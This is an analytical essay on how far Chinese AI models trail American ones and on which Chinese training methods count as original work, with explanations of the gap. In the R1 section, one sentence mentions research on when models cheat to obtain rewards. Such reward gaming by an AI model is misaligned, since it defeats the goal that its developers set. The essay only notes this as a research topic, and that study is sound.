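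News reports usually give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford's figure of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% in October. These percentages are hard to interpret because small differences between scores near the top of a test can reflect large differences in ability. A model that scores 97% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 94%, though their scores differ by only about 3%.

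### The lag in months

The gap between Chinese and American models is easier to interpret when measured in time. The usual method is to find the date when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score, but the answer depends heavily on the index.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses an index that places models and tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model of capability *C* scores

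1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test, where *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *s* is 0.1, a model ten points more capable scores 73%. Epoch AI fits these numbers to all the published results at once, so nobody has to choose weights, and a point on a hard test counts for more than a point on an easy one.

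Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by seven months on average. More recent data from Epoch AI show that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide to the gap between the countries.

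| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, on Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days |
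| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

How far Kimi K3 trails the US frontier depends on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 found that the model, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis' index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of the weight in Artificial Analysis' index at the time went to agent tasks and short programming tasks, where Chinese models do well. Epoch AI's index also covers difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old.

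In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a third scale, designed to compare models released at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures for major open-weight releases since 2024 mostly fall between two and six months, with no steady trend towards zero. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

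After Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 forecast a longer lag, estimating that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 launch to selected partners. The forecast may have been too pessimistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's scale, and Fable 5, a public model, scored almost the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. But the two scales can disagree by months, as they did for Kimi K3.

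### Why the public gap may be too small

Developers choose which results to advertise. Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. None of the tests covered hacking, biology or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise emphasises coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

In July, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability, which Moonshot had left out. Their report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%,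 against an average of 76.2% for the best American models. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) had ranked the model second in the world at office work.

Leading American laboratories also use stronger models than they sell. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch, while the public got a model of about the same capability, Fable 5, only in June. If American laboratories usually have a model three and a half months before the public gets one as capable, a three-month lag between public models could be a real lag of six or seven months. This is only an illustration, because one example can't establish a typical delay and Chinese laboratories also finish models before they release them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, but nobody outside the company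 knows how long its staff had been using it.

### What American laboratories started

Three major shifts have shaped language models since the transformer, all of them mainly from American laboratories. The first was large-scale pretraining. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that a model's errors fall along a smooth, predictable curve as its size, training text and computing power increase. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could do a new task from a few examples in the prompt. These results gave laboratories everywhere a reason to spend far more on a single model.

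Learning from human feedback came next. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind in London trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 used it to train them to follow written instructions. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same approach.

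Reasoning models were the third change. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, letting the model try many times and strengthening whatever led to success. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier GPT-4o. The company did not explain the training recipe or the reward, and it hid the raw reasoning from users.

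Two of the 21 people whom OpenAI listed as foundational contributors to o1 earned their first degrees in China, Shengjia Zhao at Tsinghua and Hongyu Ren at Peking University. Yao Shunyu, the Tencent researcher who doubted that China had enough people willing to break new paradigms, helped to open a line of research with ReAct. He devised it with colleagues at Google in 2022, while he was a doctoral student at Princeton. In ReAct, a language model alternates between reasoning in words and taking an action, such as a web search. Developers of agents around the world adopted the pattern. Because the work was done at Princeton and Google, it counts towards the record of China-educated researchers rather than that of Chinese laboratories.

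### DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention

A transformer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To choose the next word, it compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values. The program keeps the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them, and for long documents the memory they take up can become the main limit on how many users one chip can serve.

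Google researchers had already reduced this store by letting several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism, share keys and values. Noam Shazeer proposed one shared set for all heads in 2019, and a Google team proposed a few shared sets in 2023. Both methods saved memory but somewhat reduced quality. In its V2 report of May 2024, DeepSeek instead proposed compressing each token into one short list of numbers, storing only that list, and using learned weights to rebuild a separate key and value for every head.

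V2 has 128 heads in each layer, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method stores 576, of which 512 are the compressed list and 64 are a separate key that records the token's position. The key is separate because the usual way of marking position is incompatible with the compression. In DeepSeek's own tests, the method was slightly more accurate than ordinary attention and used much less memory.

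In his 2024 interview, Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention designs had evolved, and that a team then spent months making it work. Moonshot used the method in Kimi K2, Zhipu in GLM-5 and the French company Mistral in its Large 3 model. Groups at Peking University and Fudan University have worked out how to convert existing models to use it.

### GRPO

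In 2017 OpenAI published its standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, which it later used to train models on human feedback. The algorithm needs an extra network, called a critic, that estimates how well an answer is likely to turn out. It uses this estimate to reinforce answers that do better than expected. For a large language model, the critic can be as big as the model itself.

In February 2024, DeepSeek's paper on a small mathematical model replaced the critic with a comparison. The model answers each question several times, and each answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is

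*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes the steps in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems must be hard enough that only some of its attempts succeed. DeepSeek called the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It raised the small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%.

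The idea of comparing an answer with others to the same question is older than GRPO. Researchers in Amsterdam described it for simpler algorithms in 2019, and the Canadian company Cohere published a closely related method for language models in the same month that DeepSeek published GRPO. But few people training language models were using the idea, and GRPO spread quickly once DeepSeek had used it to build R1. Microsoft, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle all trained models with it in 2025. Other researchers started to fix its flaws. ByteDance and Tsinghua published a variant called DAPO, Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO, and a Singapore laboratory showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard.

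### R1 and learning to reason

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Its researchers began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They took a pretrained model that had not been taught how to answer questions and trained it with GRPO on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format.

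During training, the model began to write longer answers, check its work and go back when it found a mistake. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples at the start and more conventional training at the end. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 samples generated by R1 to teach smaller models to reason, and published the weights of all of them. *Nature* published the work in September 2025 after eight outside experts reviewed it; such review was unusual for a major language model.

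The idea of improving reasoning by trial and error was already known. Researchers at Stanford and Google had trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022, and the Allen Institute for AI published a method of rewarding checkable answers in November 2024. Moonshot announced a similar model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Before then, nobody had published a complete recipe that reached o1's level.

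Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began publicly rebuilding the rest of the pipeline. Universities that could not have reproduced o1 could now study how rewards affect reasoning, when models cheat to get them, and whether the method works outside mathematics. Much of the open research on these questions since 2025 starts from R1.

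### Sparse attention

Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the computation. OpenAI tried skipping most of these comparisons in 2019, and Google and others followed with fixed patterns that, for example, compared each token only with nearby tokens and a few distant ones. Because these patterns are fixed, they can miss a relevant distant sentence.

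In February 2025, DeepSeek and university colleagues published a version of sparse attention that the model learns during training and that runs efficiently on ordinary chips. The paper won a best paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Moonshot published a similar idea at the same time. DeepSeek's V3.2 models, later in 2025, used a simpler design. A small component that needs little compute gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. For the last token in a 128,000-token document, this cuts the full-attention comparisons by a factor of about 62, although the small component still has to score every earlier token.

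DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the design, and Zhipu used it in GLM-5, both of which suggest that it works. However, researchers already recognised the problem of long documents and this kind of solution to it. DeepSeek's contribution was to make the solution practical in a large model.

### Moonshot and the Muon optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to a model's weights. Since 2014 most researchers have used Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Keller Jordan, an American researcher who later joined OpenAI, introduced Muon with colleagues in late 2024. Muon treats a layer's weights as a single matrix. If the proposed change is the matrix *USV*ᵀ, where *S* contains the strength of the change in each direction, Muon discards *S* and applies *UV*ᵀ. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three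 directions all become 1, so the model also learns from the weak directions that the strong one would otherwise have dominated.

Jordan's group had used Muon to set speed records for training small models, but it was unclear whether it would work for large ones. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that it did after two changes. One slightly shrinks the weights during training, and the other adjusts the size of the updates for each matrix. The modified Muon needed about half as much computing as the usual method to reach the same quality. Five months later, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. It added a safeguard that scales down the query and key weights whenever attention scores grow too large, and reported that training ran without the sudden jumps in error that often spoil such runs.

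Zhipu then used Muon for GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek used it for V4. The American start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity models with it, and it became a standard option in PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use. Muon originated in the United States, but Moonshot, in China, supplied the evidence that persuaded others to risk an expensive training run on it.

### New methods in 2026

In early 2026, DeepSeek published a paper on the shortcut connections introduced in Beijing in 2015 as part of residual networks. ByteDance researchers had proposed replacing the single shortcut with several parallel ones and letting the model learn how to mix them, but the mixing could amplify signals across many layers until training broke down. DeepSeek required every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to 1, which prevents the signal from growing, and later built the design into V4. The proposal and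 the fix both came from Chinese laboratories, although they modify a component that every transformer already had.

It is hard to tell whether American frontier laboratories have adopted this or any other Chinese method of 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer describe how they build their best models. Nearly all known American users are therefore companies and institutes that publish their work, so any count of adopters understates Chinese influence by an unknown amount. Secrecy also hides American inventions, as it did with o1.

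### Training on American models' outputs

American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of taking a shortcut called distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this, in breach of OpenAI's terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out its reasoning in some requests and to grade answers in others. Such grades can supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

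DeepSeek gave its fullest reply during *Nature*'s review of R1. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had learned from web pages, some containing text generated by OpenAI's models. Defenders of the Chinese companies add that every laboratory uses one model to teach another, and that American companies trained their models on other people's writing without permission.

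The volume of exchanges alone doesn't show how much distillation helped. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 7 billion tokens, or less than 0.05% of the text used to pretrain Kimi K2. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to turn small ordinary models into reasoning models, so a few million well-chosen exchanges could matter a great deal in the later stages of training. As a possible sign of distillation, scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. The writer considered this weak evidence, because followers can also improve quickly without distillation, since they know what is possible and can concentrate on the skills that popular tests measure.

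Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether distillation and talent can make up for a large shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. If distillation explains part of the Chinese laboratories' performance, test scores overstate what they can do unaided. But distillation can't explain their methods, because Claude's output doesn't contain a design for compressed attention, and Berkeley's small model learned to reason from rewards alone.

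### Mathematics by unreleased models

The strongest evidence of what American laboratories keep private came from mathematics and computer science in autumn 2026. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), refuted two assumptions underlying hundreds of results in computer science. Researchers had believed that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The paper reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. They had also believed that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network must grow roughly with the cube of the number of points, and the paper reduces that exponent from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

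In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is an algorithm for linear programming (finding the best plan under many constraints) whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. The other disproves a conjecture about how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. On 2 December Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

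The best-known Chinese results come from competitions. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes proofs that a computer can check, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model from November 2025, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems, four months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced similar results. Competition problems have known solutions, so even a perfect score is different from answering a question that specialists have failed to solve for decades.

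Chinese models also trail American ones on tests of research-level science. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45% of a set of hard, private physics problems, compared with 72% for GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese laboratory could have an unannounced model that does better, but these companies have strong reasons to publicise such a result, and they usually release their best models within weeks. The American lead may also affect originality. If models can now prove new theorems, a laboratory with a stronger model has a better tool for finding original methods, including methods for building the next model.

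### Which methods qualify

The DeepSeek and Moonshot methods meet the two conditions for zero-to-one work, novelty and a following outside the original group, to different degrees.

| Method | Main earlier work | What outsiders did with it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention (2024) | Google's shared keys and values | adopted it; some follow-up research | borderline |
| GRPO (2024) | OpenAI's algorithm; older baselines | wide use and many variants | zero-to-one, on a modest scale |
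| R1's training recipe (2025) | OpenAI's o1 | large open research field | zero-to-one as a public method |
| Sparse attention (2025) | OpenAI's and Google's versions | adoption, mainly in China | strong one-to-ten |
| Muon at scale (2025) | Jordan's optimizer | wide adoption | strong one-to-ten |
| Constrained shortcuts (2026) | ByteDance's parallel shortcuts | too early to say | undecided |

GRPO qualifies as a zero-to-one breakthrough because few people training language models had noticed the earlier versions, and because groups in several countries now work on its variants. Latent attention is at least as inventive, but outsiders have mostly used it as a finished component, and researchers were already actively working on the problem it solved.

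R1 is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, and it deserves the credit for the new kind of product. But it kept its method secret, so DeepSeek gave other researchers the method they built on. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo called R1 work "from 1 to 100", which is right if the founding idea matters most, but not if the test is what later researchers built on.

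None of these methods founded a paradigm, whereas large-scale pretraining, human feedback and reasoning models all changed what most of the field worked on. Three cases are too few to prove much. Rough readings from the NeurIPS counts put China's share of research at 11% at the time of pretraining, 19% at the time of human feedback and 35% at the time of o1. At those shares, Chinese laboratories that were as original as others would have missed all three about 47% of the time.

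## Explanations offered for a gap

American laboratories started the three largest shifts in language models since the transformer, and Western papers lead in combining sources in ways that anticipate later work. Chance could account for much of the first fact, but many people in the field believe the gap is real. They attribute it to examinations, academic incentives, a shortage of chips, culture or China's late start. If Chinese schooling makes researchers unoriginal, they should stay unoriginal after moving to California. If a shortage of chips is the cause, the same researchers should do more original work at a laboratory that has plenty.

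### Examinations

One explanation is the examination system. The gaokao and the Olympiads reward people who quickly solve problems that someone else has set. The argument assumes that this skill has little to do with finding new problems, or even hinders it. If both premises are true, the leading laboratories recruit from a group that is no more original than average. Sinification connects Justin Yifu Lin's criticism of the imperial examinations with recent work by Huang Yasheng of MIT, who has developed the same view.

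Yao Shunyu, the Tencent researcher, has described a change in AI that would make this matter more. According to TMTPost's *10 Key Reflections on China's Tech Giant Tencent’s AI Second Half*, he thinks the field's main task has shifted from finding methods, such as one system for translation and another for Go, to finding problems. Practice at set problems would help less with the new task.

The first premise is well supported, but the second is much harder to test. The largest body of evidence on high scorers' later careers concerns starting companies. In *Entrepreneurial Reluctance*, Bai, Jia and colleagues (2022) linked the admission records of people who entered college between 1999 and 2003 to the register of all Chinese firms. Their random sample of 1.8 million people had created about 170,000 firms by 2015.

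Students at better colleges have different teachers and friends, so the economists compared people who had attended the same college. Scores varied widely within each college, partly because applicants could list only three colleges and many misjudged their chances. Within a college, people who had scored one standard deviation higher were 10% less likely to have created a firm.

Bai, Jia and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in *The Economic Journal*. *Startups or the State*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives its main figures. The final sample had 1.57 million people and 150,473 firms. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 7% less likely to found a firm, with about 68 founders per 1,000 people instead of 74. The drop was 13% among STEM graduates, 11% in economics, finance and law, and 14% in the humanities. All three drops are larger than the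 overall 7%, which could happen if high scorers tend to choose subjects whose graduates start more companies.

The economists considered three reasons for the pattern and worked out what each would imply about the firms that high scorers do start:

- If high scorers lack business ability, their firms should do worse than other people's.
- If they have the ability but dislike risk or socialising, their scores should make no difference to how well their firms do.
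- If they have the ability but also get better job offers, they should start fewer firms and do better with them.

The data fit the third reason best. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 39% greater chance of the firm becoming publicly listed and a 12% greater chance of it investing in other companies. High scorers also earned 2.6% more in their first jobs and were more likely to join the state sector, which 64% of surveyed graduates named as their first choice of employer. Their reluctance to start firms was stronger in provinces where state jobs paid relatively well. Bai and colleagues found no strong link between scores and attitudes to risk, and they say they cannot prove what causes the pattern.

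This fits poorly with the argument from examinations, because high scorers were at least as good at building companies as other people but had more attractive alternatives. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people in the United States with higher scores on a military aptitude test are more likely to own incorporated businesses. The contrast suggests that what able people do depends heavily on what their economy offers them.

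But founding a firm is an imperfect measure of original research. Most new firms copy a familiar kind of business, and a firm can grow large without a new idea. Most original AI research comes from employees and academics, so a high scorer who took a university post and opened a new field would count in this study as someone who avoided starting a firm. The people studied entered college before the Yao Class existed, and the sample probably omits Olympiad medallists who skipped the gaokao. The study is better evidence about the appeal of safe jobs than about whether examinations screen out originality.

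Employers can also look for other qualities among people who passed the same examinations. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that experience matters less in the long term than "basic skills, creativity, and passion". Hiring this way works only if enough creative people pass the examinations.

### Paper counts and short deadlines

Another explanation for the gap is researchers' incentives rather than their ability. Chinese evaluators have rewarded publishing many papers within a few years. Work that might open a new field takes longer and usually fails, so it is sensible for a young researcher to extend an established line of research instead.

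Chinese universities once paid researchers directly for publishing. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected the bonus rules of 100 universities and found that in 2016 the first author of a paper in *Nature* or *Science* received about $44,000 on average. Young academics still typically have about six years to meet their publication targets.

American evidence suggests that longer deadlines change what scientists do. Pierre Azoulay, one of the economists who measured China's home bias, and two colleagues studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which pays its scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and judges them on the long run. These biologists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, moved into newer topics, and had more flops. But the institute chooses people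 it expects to excel, and no comparison group can fully allow for that.

The Chinese government accepted much of this diagnosis. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to stop treating counts of papers in international indexes as a direct measure of quality. Evaluators were to read a few representative works instead, at least a third of them from Chinese journals. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for more long-term, stable funding and for a larger share of research spending to go to basic research. That share is now about 7%, roughly half the American figure.

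It is difficult to tell whether the 2020 reforms made research more original. They applied to the whole country at once, so there are no unreformed universities to compare against, and they coincided with the pandemic and a boom in AI. The prescience data end only three years later. Money labelled for basic research may also go to applied projects. Huang Ping, the policy scholar who wants China to concentrate on going from 1 to 10, complains, in Sinification's translation, that such projects get large sums under that label and produce little beyond papers.

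Young American academics also have about six years to win a permanent post, so Chinese incentives would have to be considerably worse than American ones to explain the gap. The explanation also applies poorly to companies, which do not promote people by counting their papers, though Yao sees a similar habit there. At the Beijing summit of January 2026, Yao said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that China gives a lot of weight to rankings and scores on public tests. Yao named DeepSeek as the exception because it focuses on what the right thing to do is and how a model feels in real use.

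### Chips, money and customers

Laboratories with little computing power must use most of it on their current products. If new paradigms now come from large experiments, those laboratories will originate fewer paradigms, however original their staff are.

Lin Junyang of Alibaba said at the summit that American computing power might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet commitments to customers. The gap in exploratory research can therefore be larger than the gap in computing power. If an American laboratory has 20 times the computing power of a Chinese one and uses 40% of it for exploratory research, while the Chinese laboratory uses 10%, the American laboratory has 80 times as much computing power for that research.

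Lin also saw an advantage in being poor, because poor laboratories have to design their algorithms and computer systems together, while rich ones waste chips on models that turn out to be useless. The methods that Chinese laboratories have published fit this account well. Latent attention, GRPO, sparse attention and Moonshot's version of Muon all save memory or computing. So does the work that Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, presented at the same event, including an attention design that Yang said was six to ten times as fast. The shortage of chips may have influenced the kind of original work these laboratories do as much as the amount.

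The first condition Yao named for a Chinese company to lead the world was chips, in particular the lithography machines needed to make them, but Yao considered people's attitudes more important. Yao said researchers in China prefer safer problems. They will quickly master pretraining, which others have shown to work, but few want to work on long-term memory or on models that keep learning, which nobody knows will work. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), another translation of the panel, Yao names OpenAI as the most likely source of the next paradigm.

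Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, agreed that China was behind in research, especially in company laboratories, but was more hopeful about exploration. According to Geopolitechs, he said that a couple of years earlier many Tsinghua professors had no AI chips while companies had tens of thousands, and that the gap had since narrowed to perhaps tenfold. He expected this to help universities work on new model designs. He also called adding more computing power the least intelligent way to raise a model's limits, and wanted laboratories to measure how much ability each unit of resources adds.

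Liang's account has changed more than anyone's. In 2024, in ChinaTalk's translation, Liang said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, but "definitely not capital". Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes leaked minutes of the May 2026 investor meeting, in which Liang attributes all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang said that the largest models now had about 800 billion active parameters (those in use at any one moment), against tens of billions in China's best. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even with all the money it was raising.

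According to the minutes, DeepSeek estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. That gap is much longer than public tests suggest, perhaps because Liang was allowing for models that American companies had not released. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine, and a founder talking to investors has good reason to name a problem that money can solve. But Liang's two explanations are compatible, because a company can overcome its lack of confidence and then find that its ideas have become too expensive to test.

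American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, though some companies get around the controls. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that training frontier models in China still relies largely on foreign chips that companies access through partners abroad, and that adapting models to Chinese chips takes engineers' time. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report that large technology firms were increasingly buying restricted Nvidia chips directly.

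A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad. It requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If enforcement works, the rule will be a strong test of the chip explanation, since the same researchers will have to work with much less computing power.

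### The sceptics' case

TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models were only months behind. He praised Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu but saw no Chinese breakthrough comparable to the transformer. He attributed this more to "mindset" than to technological constraints such as chips.

A sceptic can accept that China has world-class talent, rich companies and nearly the best models, and still point out that some of AI's founding ideas were cheap to test. Google trained the transformer on eight chips for three and a half days, and AlexNet needed two video-game graphics cards. Chinese universities and companies could easily have afforded either experiment, and American restrictions on advanced chips began only in October 2022, so a shortage of chips can't explain why neither idea came from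 a Chinese laboratory.

That argument is convincing for the period before 2020 but weaker for the years since, because pretraining at the scale of GPT-3 and reinforcement learning at the scale of o1 were expensive experiments. The earlier gap can also be explained by how little of the leading research China did then, so its absence from a short list of breakthroughs means little. Almost no one else, including most American laboratories, has produced anything comparable to the transformer since 2017, and people don't usually conclude that the staff of those American laboratories have the wrong mindset.

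Hassabis also did not say, in the report of the interview, what this mindset is or where it comes from. He may have meant a national culture or the patience of research funders. Huxiu's *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026), a Chinese essay on his giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, takes the second view. It describes an arrangement in which scientists chose the question, the company paid, and research took years. According to the essay, Alphabet now invests nearly $200 billion a year, mostly in AI, and such sums require quick financial returns. If so, American laboratories are losing the patient funding that Chinese ones lacked.

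### Culture

Huang Ping offers the fullest version of the cultural explanation, arguing that original work needs research done for its own sake, while Chinese tradition favours useful learning. He thinks modern universities have not changed this, since many Chinese researchers still want useful knowledge above all. He does not regard this as a fault and says seeking truth is not necessarily better than seeking usefulness.

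Comments from people in the industry give this explanation some support. Lin recalled that wealthy Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and doubted that wealthy Chinese would have done the same. One industry insider told Liang's interviewer that a company would normally have rejected the idea behind DeepSeek's latent attention at the decision stage, because most people lack the confidence to change a design that works. These are impressions, and Huang does not measure researchers' motives either.

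The usual objection to a cultural explanation is that culture changes slowly, while Chinese research has changed fast. China's share of NeurIPS authors, for example, nearly quadrupled in six years. But that growth is consistent with Huang's view, since he expects China to be good at extending what others began. The objection works only if originality has also changed quickly. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO, both from 2024, are some evidence that it has, since Liang said that everyone on the team behind the V2 model was local and nobody had returned from abroad.

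Attitudes may also change faster than the argument assumes. Liang grew up in a small city in Guangdong, the son of a primary school teacher. He recalled that in the 1990s, when money was easy to make there, parents who visited the family thought studying was useless. They changed their minds within a generation. Lin and Tang both said that researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s take more risks than their elders.

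The transformer was applied research, so it is a counterexample to Huang's premise about disinterested work. Mu-ming Poo, who has spent years building research institutes in China, also disagrees with Huang about motives. In the interview that CSET translated, he says China most needs scientists who are "driven to catch big fish", as opposed to those who fish only for the joy of it. Yao adds that research culture may differ more among American laboratories than between American and Chinese ones, which would make national character a poor guide to any one laboratory.

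### A late start

China may simply need more time to produce zero-to-one work, since countries that enter a field late usually learn to do what the leaders do before they do anything new. Yao said that much of the difference in language models may be a matter of time, because OpenAI was working on the current methods in 2022 and Chinese companies began in 2023. Yang Qiang, an AI researcher from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who was on the same panel, compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies built some of the world's leading applications, such as WeChat.

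American science also once lagged behind the country's economy. The United States had become the world's largest economy by about 1890, but between 1901 and 1929 scientists working there won five Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine, while those working in Germany won about 25. In the 1930s the two countries won about ten each, and after the war the United States was far ahead. Part of that later lead came from scientists who had fled the Nazis, so time alone did not produce it.

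Observers explained the early American record in basic science much as people now explain China's. Alexis de Tocqueville devoted a chapter of *Democracy in America* to why Americans preferred practical science to theory. In 1883 the physicist Henry Rowland urged Americans to do more pure science, and warned that if they were content with applications they would end up like the Chinese, who in his view had made no progress for generations. The United States came to lead the world in basic physics within a lifetime of Rowland's warning.

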